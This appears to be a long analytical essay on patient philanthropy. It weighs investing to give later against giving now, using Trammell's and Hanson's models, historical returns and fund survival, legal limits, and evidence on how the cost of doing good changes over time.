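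A smaller patient fund waits longer, and gains more from waiting. The last column below compares the good it does, as the patient funder would count it, with the good it would do by spending 3% a year like its partner:

| Patient fund, alongside $100 million of impatient money | Years before it spends anything | Good done, compared with spending at the impatient rate |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 46 | 2.2 times |
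| $10 million | 114 | 7 times |
| $1 million | 190 | 30 times |

This example illustrates Trammell's result that the relative gain from patience grows without limit as the patient funder's share of the money shrinks to zero. A small donor who spends on the same schedule as everyone else adds 1% to a budget that she already considers too large in the early years and too small later. By waiting, she can fund years when there would otherwise be much less money. But the chance of avoiding the catastrophe for 190 years is only about 15%, so she will probably never spend anything.

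Trammell roughly estimated that a patient donor to a narrow cause with one other funder of equal size would wait about fifty years before giving. For a donor who wants to raise people's consumption in general, he suggested roughly a thousand years, because she would have to wait until she owned a large share of the world's wealth. He said the fund would probably not last that long, but the plan would still maximise expected wellbeing. Even a 0.5% yearly risk of loss leaves a fund with about a 1 in 150 chance of surviving a thousand years. Trammell and the writer Gwern Branwen disagree about how well charitable funds survive.

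Impatient funders also have what Trammell calls a "first-mover advantage". They can spend quickly, knowing that patient funders will not abandon the cause afterwards. Both sides could often do better by making a deal. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* considers a deal in which a patient funder subsidises impatient funders to spend later, for example by offering to match postponed gifts. Trammell found that the patient funder often does best to invest everything until it can afford subsidies large enough to produce the spending schedule it wants.

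American law can prevent this strategy because it generally requires private foundations to pay out at least 5% of their assets a year, although charitable trusts may be able to avoid the rule. In Trammell's model, a patient funder with a tiny share of the total budget would be willing to give up almost all of its money to escape a requirement to spend at the impatient rate. A legislator who thinks present needs matter more would see that willingness as a good reason to keep the rule.

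Trammell's model also assumes that other funders cut back when someone else pays. *Heterogeneity, impatience, and dynamic private provision of a discrete public good* studies projects that must be finished before anyone benefits, such as a bridge. In these projects, one person's gift encourages the others to give more if all contributors are equally impatient, but if they differ in patience, the result depends on how much. An early gift that persuades other donors to join is worth more than the model implies. A gift to a cause whose existing funders give for the satisfaction of giving and don't adjust their plans is also worth more, although in the example above the patient funder still waits 23 years.

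### Are investors really paid for impatience?

Shares return more than safe investments mainly because they are risky. In his interview, Trammell set this aside and assumed a single low-risk return, but the difference matters a great deal. If shares return 5% after inflation and safe investments return 1%, four of the five points are compensation for risk, and the Ramsey rule has to account for only the remaining 1%. With 2% growth and a curvature of 1, ρ would be minus 1%, so there would be no impatience for the donor to profit from. A commenter on Trammell's post objected similarly that safe investments have sometimes gained and sometimes lost value in real terms. Low safe returns do not prove that people are patient, because people also save as a precaution against bad times, which pushes those returns down. But they do mean that a donor cannot infer impatience from stock returns.

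A patient giver can still buy shares and earn the extra return. But shares tend to fall when people are getting poorer, which is when her money would do the most good, and patience doesn't remove that risk. Michael Dickens (2022), in *Should Patient Philanthropists Invest Differently?*, concluded that donors with low discount rates should in theory invest like anyone else, and in practice should favour risky and hard-to-sell investments only slightly more.

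Risk also makes average returns misleading. *Effective Altruism Spending Strategies* assumes that shares in small, cheaply priced companies earn an average of 6.5% a year, but their returns vary so much that the money typically compounds at only 4.3%. Over 50 years, the average outcome is about 23 times the original investment and the typical one about 8 times. A few lucky outcomes account for the difference. If spending has diminishing returns, those outcomes raise the average amount of good done much less than they raise the average amount of money.

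Psychological evidence does not settle the matter either. *Time Preference and Tax Burden Acceptance* (2026) notes that when study participants choose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, their answers partly reflect things other than pure time preference. Trammell thought the most likely flaw in his argument was that people might not have any pure time preference. He cited work by Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson suggesting that people may discount later payments because they are less sure what those payments will be worth. On balance, he still believed that people are impatient, partly because one study found that impatience explained more of the variation in retirement saving than attitudes to risk did.

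### When patience is shared, or mistaken

Some philosophers think a little pure time preference is justified. Andreas Mogensen, for example, argues that the global community has stronger duties to its nearer descendants. A donor who accepts this has to subtract her own discount rate from everyone else's when she works out her gain from waiting. If investors discount at 2%, she discounts at 1%, and her fund has a 1% yearly risk of loss, she gains nothing by waiting.

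*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* raises the worry that a patient donor overrules the people she wants to help. This worry has less force over a century, because the money would go to different people in 2126, and people alive today have no special authority to decide how little those recipients' wellbeing counts.

If the other funders are just as patient, a patient giver has no impatience to gain from. They should all act as one large fund and together spend the share that the formula gives. Before the 2020 interview, Trammell made a rough estimate that donors in the effective altruism movement were spending about 5% of their assets a year. With a curvature of 1, this would be right only if the yearly risk of loss were also 5%, and he thought that risk was rather high. Good Ventures was paying out about 2%. A patient donor who puts the risk at 1% should save, because even 2% is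 too fast, while one who puts it at 4% should give now to make up the shortfall.

If patience became common enough, it would also drive returns down, as Hanson expected. Trammell argued that this makes the present an unusually good time to save. Wiblin pointed out that returns have been high for as long as people have been lending, about 5,000 years, so it would be surprising if the opportunity were about to disappear. Trammell replied that earlier savers kept losing their property to invaders, and that patient savers could build up wealth only if their property rights were secure.

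After readers questioned the 2018 argument, Trammell added to the post that it applies only to donors who want to improve people's lives at the time they spend the money. Research and work to prevent existential catastrophes can do most of their good long afterwards, so the price of present consumption is a poor guide to their worth. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on...* argues that the case for patience does not carry over straightforwardly to people who want to improve the very long-run future. It tentatively advises them to spend rather than save, and if anything, its case for saving is slightly stronger for those who think the next few decades matter most.

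## Do investments and charitable funds survive and grow for that long?

A patient giver gains from waiting only if her investments keep earning a good return and somebody still spends the money as she intended. Economists have good records of returns, the rate *r*, for about 150 years. Estimates of *h*, the yearly risk of loss, rest on much less evidence: the histories of a few famous funds and arguments about why so many others disappeared.

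### What investments have earned

For *The Rate of Return on Everything, 1870–2015*, Jordà, Knoll and colleagues (2017) collected yearly returns on shares, housing, government bonds and short-term government bills in 16 countries that are now rich. *Rates of Return on Everything*, a summary by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, which sponsored the database, puts the average real return on both shares and housing at about 7% a year. *Long-Term Real Rates of Return*, which reports an earlier version of the figures, gives 8% for housing, 2.5% for bonds and 1% for bills.

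These are simple averages of each year's return, and money compounds more slowly than that when returns vary widely. A fund that gains 50% one year and loses 50% the next has an average return of zero, but it has lost a quarter of its money. Shares in the 16 countries compounded at a little under 5% a year. Housing returns are steadier, so their compound rate is closer to the simple average, but a charity cannot easily invest in a country's entire housing stock.

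The other main source is the *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026), published with the bank UBS. It covers 35 markets, with records that start in 1900. After inflation, a dollar in American shares grew to $3,296 by the end of 2025, a dollar in American government bonds to $7.50, and a dollar in Treasury bills to $1.80.

| Investment | Where and when | Real return a year |
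|---|---|---|
| Shares | United States, 1900–2025 | 6.6% |
| Government bonds | United States, 1900–2025 | 1.6% |
| Government bills | United States, 1900–2025 | 0.5% |
| Shares | Developed markets, 1900–2025 | about 5.4% |
| Shares | Emerging markets, 1900–2025 | about 3.9% |

The yearbook gives the last two returns in dollars before inflation, as 8.5% and 6.9%. The table takes off American inflation of 2.9%.

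Records like these overstate returns if they leave out markets that vanished. Shareholders lost everything in Russia after the 1917 revolution and in China after the 1949 revolution. Dimson and colleagues count both as total losses in their world index, but neither country had a large share of the world's stock market in 1900, so the correction is small. Nationwide seizures cost investors about 0.05% a year on average across the 23 countries in the yearbook's 2018 edition, weighted by market size. Gwern Branwen suggested that a proper correction would lower the expected return for the 20th century to about 2%. The yearbook's figures are well above that, even for emerging markets.

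The 0.05% figure applies only to a fund that holds shares in many countries. A Russian donor who kept all her money in Russia lost it in the revolution. Even without a revolution, shares and bonds have both lost more than 70% of their real value on several occasions. A mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds never fell by more than half.

INET reports that returns on wealth exceeded economic growth in more countries and more years than the economist Thomas Piketty had found, and by a wider margin. The only exceptions were in or near wartime. Safe assets earned much less, between 1% and 3% a year in peacetime, while the 16 economies grew by roughly 3% a year. Hanson's premise therefore holds for a donor who accepts the risks of shares or property, but not for one who keeps her fund in government bonds.

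Returns have been lower recently. Yearbook co-author Paul Marsh told Funds Society that world shares have earned 3.5% a year after inflation in the 21st century. He expects money to compound more slowly from now on, according to Investment Officer. Over a hundred years, a 5% annual return multiplies a fund by 132, and a 3.5% return multiplies it by 31.

Charities often earn less than the market. *Investment Returns of Nonprofit Endowments*, an NBER paper by Andrew Lo, Egor Matveyev and Stefan Zeume, covers about 40,000 American endowments, using tax returns for 2008 to 2020. The endowments earned 4.3% a year on average after costs, while a cautious mix of standard investments earned 6.7%. Small funds did worst. A fund that lagged by that much for a century would end up with about a tenth of what the standard mix would have produced. A donor can avoid most of this shortfall by choosing a cheap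 index fund, as long as her successors keep the money there.

### How far back the evidence goes

Hanson claimed that investment returns had exceeded economic growth for 3,000 years, according to *Investment and Inefficient Charity*. But records of shares cover only about 150 of those years. Records of lending go back further. In *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates 1311-2022*, Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2022) analysed seven centuries of interest rates in advanced economies and found a persistent decline since the Renaissance.

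Schmelzing (2020), in *Global real rates, 1311–2018*, also compared interest with growth. He used German mortgages, which were relatively safe because land and buildings secured them. Over the past 500 years, their real return exceeded growth by just under 2.5 percentage points on average. But the gap shrank by about 0.01 points a year, and a straight line with that average and slope reaches zero at about the present day. A reader asked how he could leave out China and India, whose economies were larger than Europe's for much of the period.

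The evidence for earlier centuries is only indirect. According to *Unpayable debt* (Hartley and Kallis, 2021), growth before the 19th century was rarely much above 0.3% a year. Hanson is therefore probably right about what lenders charged, but nobody knows how much they kept after defaults, wars and confiscation.

Simple arithmetic suggests that early German fortunes did not outgrow the economy for long. A fund that outgrew the economy by 2.5% a year for 500 years would become more than 200,000 times larger relative to it. If the fund started at a millionth of the country's yearly output, it would now equal about a fifth of that output. No German family or charity has a fortune that large, so every early fortune must have been spent, divided, taxed or lost.

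### What happened to old funds

The idea for Franklin's two trusts came from a 1784 parody by the French mathematician Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour, in which Franklin favoured investing money for centuries to pay for utopian projects. *Investing to Give* (Hoeijmakers, 2020) recounts that Franklin thanked him for the idea and put it in his will. The trusts were to lend to young craftsmen at 5%. Franklin calculated that each would hold £131,000 after a century, when each city could spend £100,000 and leave the rest to grow. Both funds lasted the full two hundred years but fell far short of his forecast. They grew by about 2% a year in real terms, but that figure leaves out what the cities spent halfway through, so the investments did somewhat better.

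Wellington Burt, a Michigan timber magnate who died in 1919, left most of his fortune in a trust for distant descendants. Gwern estimates in *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* that the trustees turned the equivalent of about $400 million into $100 million over almost a century, a real loss of 75%, or about 1.5% a year. The trust made only small payments and had a few minor legal defeats, with no scandal or seizure. The same money would have grown to more than $100 billion at the long-run return on American shares. Burt's trust was private, but a charity's trustees could invest just as badly.

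Islamic law provides far more cases. A waqf is a permanent endowment, usually of land or buildings, whose income pays for whatever the founder specified. Gwern argues that there must have been tens of thousands of waqfs, and that very few survive or ever grew. Modern governments in countries with large Muslim populations heavily regulated or banned them, and sometimes took their property. Their failure to grow is weak evidence about compounding, because waqfs generally spent their income. Most were also not purely charitable. Adıgüzel and Kuran (2024) studied deeds from Istanbul between 1453 and 1923 and concluded that ordinary founders used waqfs mainly to shelter wealth. The eventual loss of that property is more worrying for a donor today because protecting it was the founders' main aim.

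Gwern concludes that a fund attracts enemies as it grows. By his account, the Catholic Church owned about a quarter of England before the Crown seized much of its land in the 1530s, even though English property rights were otherwise unusually secure. In 16th-century Japan, the warlord Oda Nobunaga destroyed several Buddhist monasteries that had become rich enough to act as military powers. This danger is distant for a small donor. A fund of $10,000 growing at 5% a year would reach $173 million after 200 years, which is less than many foundations hold now.

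### What the law allows

English law and the legal systems descended from it limit how long the dead can control property. Under the traditional rule against perpetuities, a private trust must settle who owns its property within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the trust began. Burt's will made his heirs wait nearly as long as the rule allowed, until 21 years after the death of his last surviving grandchild.

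Charitable trusts can usually last for ever, but they face limits on accumulating income, or reinvesting it instead of spending it. In England and Wales, the Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009 generally allows a charitable trust to accumulate income for only 21 years. This limit doesn't apply to rises in the price of the trust's investments, so a fund can still grow by holding shares that pay small dividends.

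Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, tried to let money grow for much longer. In the middle of the 20th century he put a few million dollars into trusts that were meant to grow for 500 to 1,000 years and then pay for the government of Pennsylvania. In the 1970s the state's courts ruled that accumulating the income for so long was unreasonable, and the trustees had to pay it out.

American private foundations also have to meet the 5% payout rule. A foundation that earns a real 5% can pay this and stay about the same size. If it earns 3.5%, it will have about a fifth of its real value left after a century. But other parts of American tax law encourage saving. Galle (2016) notes in *Pay It Forward* that donors can typically deduct the whole gift at once, however long the foundation then keeps it. He estimated that American foundations and similar bodies held about $1 trillion.

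*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who says that patient philanthropy is illegal in most Western democracies. His claim fits Holdeen's trusts well, but it is too strong for a charity that invests for a few decades and can spend the money at any time. Many universities and foundations do this openly. The same post defends the legal limits, arguing that without them foundations could accumulate wealth and power indefinitely.

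### The arithmetic of losses

If a fund earns a return of *r* each year and has a probability *h* of being lost that year, its expected size changes by a factor of (1 + *r*)(1 − *h*) each year, while its chance of survival shrinks by a factor of (1 − *h*). Its expected size can therefore grow even as it becomes less likely to survive long enough to give any money away.

One reader used this point against Hanson's googol dollars. If the fund has a 1% risk of being lost each year, its chance of lasting 12,000 years is about 4 in 10^53, compared with 30% if the annual risk is 0.01%. The reader's calculation is right, but it does not make the investment a bad one in expected value. With a 2% return and a 1% risk, the fund's expected size still grows by 0.98% a year, reaching about 10^51 times the original sum after 12,000 years, though all of that expected value comes from the very unlikely case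 in which the fund survives.

Gwern starts from an estimate that 99% of businesses and organisations die within a century, or about 4.5% a year. At that rate, the expected size of a fund earning a 2% return falls by 2.6% a year. Its chance of surviving 12,000 years is 1 in 10^240, which far outweighs the googol-fold (10^100) growth in Hanson's argument.

The next table shows the expected size of a fund after one century as a multiple of the original gift.

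| Yearly risk of loss | Chance of lasting 100 years | At a 2% return | At a 3.5% return | At a 5% return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% | 4.4 | 19 | 80 |
| 1% | 37% | 2.7 | 11 | 48 |
| 2% | 13% | 0.96 | 4.1 | 17 |
| 4.5% | 1% | 0.07 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

Even with Gwern's risk, a fund that earns 5% grows very slightly in expectation, but it meets the break-even condition only if *c* and *f* add up to less than 0.3%.

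Limits on growth make very long waits look much worse. Suppose $10,000 grows at 2% a year until it equals today's world output of about $100 trillion, which takes about 1,160 years, and then stops growing. With a 1% risk of loss each year, the fund has about a 1 in 120,000 chance of surviving that long, and its expected value is about 84,000 times the original sum. If the trustees then wait another thousand years with no growth, the expected value falls below four times the original sum. Hanson's case for waiting 12,000 years requires the fund both to survive and to keep earning returns for the whole period.

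### Gwern and Trammell on why funds fail

Trammell's own estimate of the risk is much lower than 4.5%. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he had taken a cursory look at institutions from the past thousand years. For those that explicitly aimed to last and had well-defined values, he tentatively put the combined risk of seizure and value drift at 0.5% a year. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on long-term risks, has estimated that nations cease to exist at about the same rate.

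In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell made three objections to Gwern's use of history. The first was that many failed charities may never have been meant to last for ever. Gwern replied that most of them plainly were. Medieval donors paid for yearly masses until the Second Coming, families endowed the care of graves for all future generations, and Islamic law did not allow a temporary waqf. Few of these institutions closed because they had reached a planned end date. Gwern's argument is more convincing on this point, although a founder who wanted a temple to stand for ever may not have planned its finances as carefully as someone trying to accumulate money.

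Trammell's second objection is that a single event can destroy many funds at once. Suppose a conquest that destroys every waqf in a region has a 0.5% chance of happening each year. A waqf then has about a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. If somebody splits a billion-dollar waqf into a billion one-dollar waqfs and none survives, it would be a mistake to conclude that each had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of surviving, because a single conquest could have destroyed them all.

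Gwern answered that separate waqfs had separate managers, tasks and property, so a billion failures would still be a valid observation. He accepted that correlation affects how confident anyone can be in the survival rate, but said "the percentage is what it is". Trammell replied that he meant any number of closures can be compatible with a fairly low yearly risk, not that waqfs really split.

Trammell is right that a thousand temples that fell to one change of religion count as closer to one failure than to a thousand. Gwern can still point to several separate waves of failures, in the Roman world, India, China, Japan, England and the Middle East, but these fit a low annual failure rate nearly as well as a high one. At 0.5% a year, an endowment from 1,900 years ago would have about a 1 in 14,000 chance of surviving, so it is no surprise that Gwern knows of none that survive from Greece or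 Rome.

Evidence about single centuries would separate the two estimates better. At Trammell's failure rate, 61% of funds survive a century, and at Gwern's, 1% do. Franklin's funds and the old colleges of Oxford and Cambridge support Trammell's lower failure rate, but people remember them because they lasted. The 99% failure figure is biased the other way, since it includes businesses, which often close because they run into debt or lose their customers. A fund that only holds shares faces neither danger. A fair test would follow every charitable fund founded in a given period.

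The third dispute is about whether larger funds face more danger. Trammell argued that history counts against very long-lived funds only if the danger rises as they grow. He doubted that it does, since governments and mobs have attacked poor minorities as well as rich churches. Gwern found the comparison unhelpful because poor people have almost nothing to seize, and said that several of his reasons against perpetual funds did not depend on size. His examples from England and Japan make it likely that size matters at some point, but they do not show that a fund worth a few million dollars faces more danger than one worth a few thousand.

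### When nobody knows the risk

Carl Shulman instead objected that Gwern's calculation, which compounds a 99% failure rate over 120 centuries, assumes the risk will never change. Shulman thinks asset seizures have become much rarer in advanced societies and could become extremely rare, for example under a stable world government or an automated legal system built to last. If there is any real chance of this, most of the expected value of a long investment comes from scenarios where the risk of loss is low.

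The reasoning comes from the economist Martin Weitzman, who applied it to discount rates. Suppose Trammell's annual risk of 0.5% and Gwern's of 4.5% are equally likely to be right, and the true risk never changes. The average of the two is 2.5%. But after a century, nearly all the expected survival comes from the possibility that Trammell is right. The overall chance of survival is 31%, the same as under a steady annual risk of 1.2%. Over a thousand years, the equivalent steady risk is less than 0.6%. A donor who gives Trammell only a one in ten chance of being right should still put the chance of survival at about a tenth of what Trammell predicts.

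Hanson's flat 1 in 1,000 makes more sense on this reading, as the chance that the world becomes safe enough for a fund to last 12,000 years. Gwern replied that unlikely bad outcomes have to count as well as unlikely good ones, and that a model should include the dangers that grow with a fund's size. Otherwise the argument becomes a version of Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward overrides everything else. Other readers doubted that seizure was becoming less likely, and one expected it to become more likely as governments grew. Shulman himself called Hanson's comparison "pretty questionable", because a donor could instead try to make such a stable future more likely, for instance by preventing a nuclear war.

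The effect depends on rates staying high or low for a long time. If the risk were drawn afresh each year, good and bad years would even out and the average would be the right figure to use. Farmer, Geanakoplos and colleagues (2014), in *Discounting the Distant Future*, worked this out for interest rates that wander but drift back towards an average. In their model, the rate for discounting the very distant future is

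*r*∞ = *m* − *k*² / 2*α*²

Here *m* is the average interest rate, *k* is the size of its random movements, and *α* is the speed at which it returns to the average. Larger movements and a slower return to the average both lower the long-run rate. Fitted to between 87 and 318 years of data from 14 countries, the model gives a long-run rate of 2.1% for the United States, where the average rate was 2.6%, and 1.1% for Argentina, where the average rate was 2.4%. The long-run rate was negative in five countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, which all had periods of runaway inflation.

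Those rates convert future money into present money. Uncertain returns have the opposite effect on the expected size of a donor's future fund. If the annual return for the next century is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the fund's expected size is 67 times the original amount, compared with 19 times at a guaranteed 3%. Nearly all of the 67 comes from the 5% case. That may also be the case in which the economy has grown fastest and people need the money least, so the expected size of the fund overstates the expected good.

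### Value drift

A fund can also survive but stop serving its purpose. This value drift affects individuals as well as institutions. Small surveys of people in effective altruism suggest that around 10% a year stop acting on their commitment, although one found a lower rate among wealthier people. At 10% a year, only 35% would still intend to give after a decade, and a real return of 5% would not make up for this loss. Hanson's premise that a living donor can look after her own money is therefore doubtful, unless she puts it where she cannot take it back.

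Institutions seem to drift more slowly, but the evidence is thin. *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, an essay in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*, combines data on foundations' donors with a large archive of tax returns. A foundation's overhead, meaning its administrative costs relative to its grants, jumps by about 12% as soon as its last living donor dies. A foundation that had been spending $10 on administration for every $100 of grants would then spend about $11.20. The added cost is real but tiny compared with losing the whole fund. Overhead also doesn't measure whether the grants still go to causes the donor would have chosen.

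Gwern mentions the Ford Foundation, which conservative critics say liberals captured after its founders were gone. A strict charter can prevent that, but the purpose it protects may become useless or harmful. A loose charter lets managers respond to new needs, but also lets them replace the founder's aims with their own. Sandberg's figure for nations does not account for this problem, because a country can last for centuries while its values change completely.

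### Founders Pledge's report and fund

In *Investing to Give*, Sjir Hoeijmakers of Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, considers a hypothetical member with $1 million who could give it now or invest it in shares for ten years. His model multiplies three factors: the financial return, the chance that the money is still available for good purposes (the "persistence factor"), and the change in how much good each dollar can do.

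Hoeijmakers estimated that waiting had a 70% chance of doing more good than giving now, and that on average it would do nine times as much. The 90% range ran from a tenth as much to nearly forty times as much. For aid to people alive today, waiting would do 2.1 times as much good on average and had a 50% chance of doing more. For preventing animal suffering, the figures were 4.2 times and 60%.

Most of the ninefold gain must come from finding much better things to fund, because ten years at a real 5% return multiplies money by only 1.6. That part of the estimate relied largely on a survey of experts, many of whom saw a meaningful chance that research would make giving more than ten times as effective. Hoeijmakers noted that the experts did not all agree and that the survey had important limitations. He found that persistence mattered least of the three factors, because a well-designed fund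 could legally bind itself to charitable spending and become independent of Founders Pledge. This is reasonable over ten years, when an annual risk of 0.5% reduces the expected value by about 5%, though Gwern's 4.5% would reduce it by 37%.

Hoeijmakers also valued the freedom to "watch then pounce", because a donor who has invested still has money to fund an exceptional opportunity when it appears. He made his recommendation for individual donors and thought it became less valid for budgets above $100 million, since a fund that large would change how much money the best projects receive in any one year.

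Founders Pledge launched its own long-term fund in 2021. *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* says it began with $1 million from founding supporters. Founders Pledge's page *Patient Philanthropy Fund* lists its current investments as $3,249,320. The money is invested in a low-cost global index fund, and Founders Pledge pays the running costs. A committee that includes Trammell and Hoeijmakers decides when to spend it, which could be in a few years or several centuries.

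Until an exceptional opportunity appears, the committee makes only small yearly grants, worth less than 1% of the fund, to keep in practice. It gave $2,000 in 2023 and $2,600 in 2024. In 2025 it gave $5,393 to METR, an organisation that measures how fast AI systems are becoming more capable. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income, still accepts donations for the fund but no longer recommends it. It now recommends only organisations backed by evaluators that it has investigated and chosen to rely on.

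Once the fund reaches $10 million, it may add other kinds of investment, such as shares in private companies. It will become an independent charity when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it holds at least $10 million by then. With no new gifts and a real return of 5%, it would take about 23 years to reach $10 million in today's money.

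## Does aid given today compound too, and does doing good become dearer?

A fund that earns 3.5% to 5% a year after inflation, with a yearly risk of loss of 0.5% to 1%, grows by about 2.5% to 4.5% a year in expectation. Waiting does more good only if this growth rate exceeds the sum of *c*, the rate at which the cost of doing good rises, and *f*, the rate at which the benefits of an early gift grow. Both are harder to measure than investment returns, because there is no price index for doing good and few researchers follow aid recipients for more than a few years.

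### What recipients gain over twenty years

Some of the best evidence on *f* comes from Kenya, where a randomised trial gave some schoolchildren two to three more years of treatment for intestinal worms than others. Hamory, Miguel and colleagues (2021) followed up the participants up to twenty years later, with an effective tracking rate of 84%. Those who had received the extra treatment spent 14% more than the comparison group and earned 13% more per hour. They also worked 9% more hours outside farming and were 9% more likely to live in a town or city. Because deworming is so cheap, the researchers estimated its return to society at 37% a year, which they called conservative.

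Men and older participants made most of these gains. The research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action notes in *Long-run and Intergenerational Impacts of Child Health Gains from Deworming in Kenya* that women gained more than men in school enrolment, test scores and reported health. This didn't lead to higher earnings for them, probably because they had fewer economic opportunities.

The 37% is an internal rate of return, meaning the discount rate at which all the later benefits are worth what the programme cost. It does not mean that the benefits grew by 37% every year. If they had all arrived ten years after treatment, each dollar would have produced about $23. That is an excellent return, but a donor who pays for deworming in 2036 can get the same return if there are still children with worms.

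The result also comes from a single trial, and researchers have argued for years about whether mass deworming does much good. *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic* describes several reviews that found no average effect on nutrition or schooling, and another that used more of the same studies and found significant gains, mainly in weight. Their latest estimates of weight gain are almost identical, at 0.11 kg and 0.13 kg per child, but the margin of error around the lower one just includes zero. Trials that treated only infected children found large benefits, so the value of a programme depends heavily on how many children have worms. GiveWell's past ratings of deworming programmes ranged from 38 times as good as handing out cash in Kenya to worse than doing nothing on one island in Zanzibar. It has since adjusted its estimates for benefits that fade with time.

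GiveWell (2026) estimates that GiveDirectly's main cash programme does three to four times as much good as GiveWell previously thought. GiveDirectly (2024) explains that the change came from new data on local economies, recipients' spending and child mortality. These findings raise the estimated value of a cash gift, but they don't show that its value keeps growing.

Trials of cash transfers suggested that a family that buys a tin roof earns at least 19% a year on it, because it no longer has to replace its roof every two years. But the family can't reinvest the savings in another roof for the same house, so it will spend them on food, school fees or some less profitable investment.

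### Why the early returns fade

According to Christiano's 2013 post, a gift can keep growing faster than the economy only if the return on that kind of investment, multiplied by the share of the gains reinvested in it, exceeds economic growth. If an investment pays 37% and families put a tenth of the proceeds into something equally good, the benefits grow at 3.7%. They would have to reinvest everything at the same return to sustain 37%, and if they managed that, one gift would eventually account for the whole economy.

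An investor can avoid this for much longer, since she collects her profits and moves them to whatever looks most promising. Donors usually lose control of the gains, which spread to employers, neighbours and children. Christiano thought a gift to a growing group of people who share the donor's aims might be an exception, because they too would look for the best use of whatever they gained.

Wiblin (2015), in *An under-appreciated observation about giving now vs later*, illustrates the argument with a gift whose benefits grow by 20% in the first year, 18% in the second, and so on down to 4% in the ninth, then by 3% a year forever. A fund earns 5% throughout. After nine years, the gift is worth 2.7 times the original sum and the fund 1.6 times. The fund catches up about forty years after the gift is made.

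Carl Shulman pointed out that the forty years apply to a donor who invests and never gives. A donor who waits one year and then gives still gets the fast early growth, so by the ninth year she is about 1% ahead of a donor who gave immediately, and soon about 2%. If she waits 28 years, she ends up 71% ahead. But this requires giving opportunities in 28 years to be as good as today's. Wiblin calculated that if the best opportunities got 2% worse each year, a donor who waited would never catch up.

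Even 3% may be too high for *f* once a gift passes to the next generation. In the comments on *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, one reader argued that children in poor countries inherit much less than all of any rise in their parents' income. Another replied that they inherit more of it than children in rich countries do, and that there are more of them. Suppose a recipient's income rises by 14%, and each of her two children inherits half of that advantage. Two people are then each 7% better off. If wellbeing depends on percentage changes in income, the total gain is the same as before, and *f* is zero. Innovations for Poverty Action lists results for the children of the dewormed Kenyans as forthcoming, which would test this directly.

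Donors also risk counting economic growth twice. Hanson counted it in *f* and set *c* at zero, while Trammell counted it in *c* and set *f* at zero. Incomes at the world's 10th percentile have grown by about 2.6% a year. If a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, *c* and *f* add up to 2.6% either way. A donor who included the 2.6% in both would get 5.2% and wrongly conclude that she had to give soon.

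### Do the best opportunities run out?

Hassenfeld replied to Hanson in 2013 that donors use up the cheapest opportunities first. *Investment and Inefficient Charity* records his examples of vaccines and iodised salt. Iodised salt may have been the best buy of the 1960s, but by 2013 health programmes had found and supplied most of the places that lacked iodine.

He was right that the cheapest work gets done, but he underestimated how much money could still do for unvaccinated children. New Incentives, a charity that pays Nigerian parents to have their babies vaccinated, spends $146 for each additional infant vaccinated. In 2026 the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, which works with Good Ventures, paid $6.1 million to send vaccination teams to remote communities in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

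GiveWell's estimates of the cost of saving a life look like strong support for Hassenfeld:

| Date | Programme | Estimated cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | VillageReach (vaccine delivery) | $545 |
| May 2012 | Against Malaria Foundation (bednets) | $1,600–1,700 |
| End of 2012 | Against Malaria Foundation | $2,300 |
| Grants made in 2020 | Against Malaria Foundation | $4,500 |
| Grants made in 2022–24 | Against Malaria Foundation | $5,500 |
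| Grants made in 2022–24 | Helen Keller Intl (vitamin A), the cheapest of four | $3,500 |

The figures for May 2012 come from GiveWell's *Update on Against Malaria Foundation’s costs*, those for 2020 from GiveWell (2021), and those for 2022–24 from a page that GiveWell (2021) updated in November 2025.

GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life with bednets rose by roughly 8% a year after inflation between May 2012 and about 2023, but only about 5% a year if we start from the end of 2012. The rates differ because GiveWell corrected a problem in its analysis between May and the end of 2012, which raised the estimate by about a third. Since 2020 the estimate has barely changed after inflation. The price of delivering a net has also hardly changed, from $5.54 in 2012 to about $6 in 2022–24.

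Much of the early rise therefore came from correcting optimistic estimates. An evaluator who picks the charity with the best-looking figure will tend to pick one whose figure is too good, and closer study will then make that charity look worse. VillageReach was GiveWell's top charity in 2009 and 2010, but when GiveWell reassessed its pilot project in 2011, it found the evidence weaker than it had seemed. In 2012, the Against Malaria Foundation still claimed on its website that $100 could save a life.

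Some of the rise is probably real, and GiveWell's worked example for Guinea in 2020 shows how it could happen. A gift of $4,500 delivers about 1,000 nets, of which 795 get used, and these protect 1,431 people. About twelve of them would normally die each year from all causes, and the nets reduce that to 11.4. Over the 2.1 years that a net lasts, the gift prevents 1.3 deaths. GiveWell lowers this to one, because other funders will respond by moving some of their money elsewhere. If better hospitals and richer families had already halved the death rate, and nets still prevented the same share of deaths, the same gift would save half as many lives, at $9,000 each. GiveWell generally expects the cost to rise over time.

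This trend briefly reversed in 2025, when the American government froze payments and ended projects, leaving gaps in programmes it had funded. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026), GiveWell made 25 grants worth $53 million in direct response, two-thirds of it for preventing or treating malaria. GiveWell directed $427 million in total that year and expected its grants to save about 86,000 lives. Some of the money went to programmes with other aims, so the expected cost per life saved averaged less than $5,000.

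Patient donors want to keep money in reserve for emergencies like these cuts, but GiveWell did not need a century-old fund to respond. It started the year with $413 million available, nearly enough for all the grants it went on to approve.

By 2026 money was becoming more plentiful. *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (GiveWell, 2026) announced that GiveWell would fund programmes that do at least six times as much good as giving cash to someone who lives on $2.15 a day, down from eight times. The least effective grants that qualify now cost a third more for the same benefit, although GiveWell says most of what it funds is well above this minimum.

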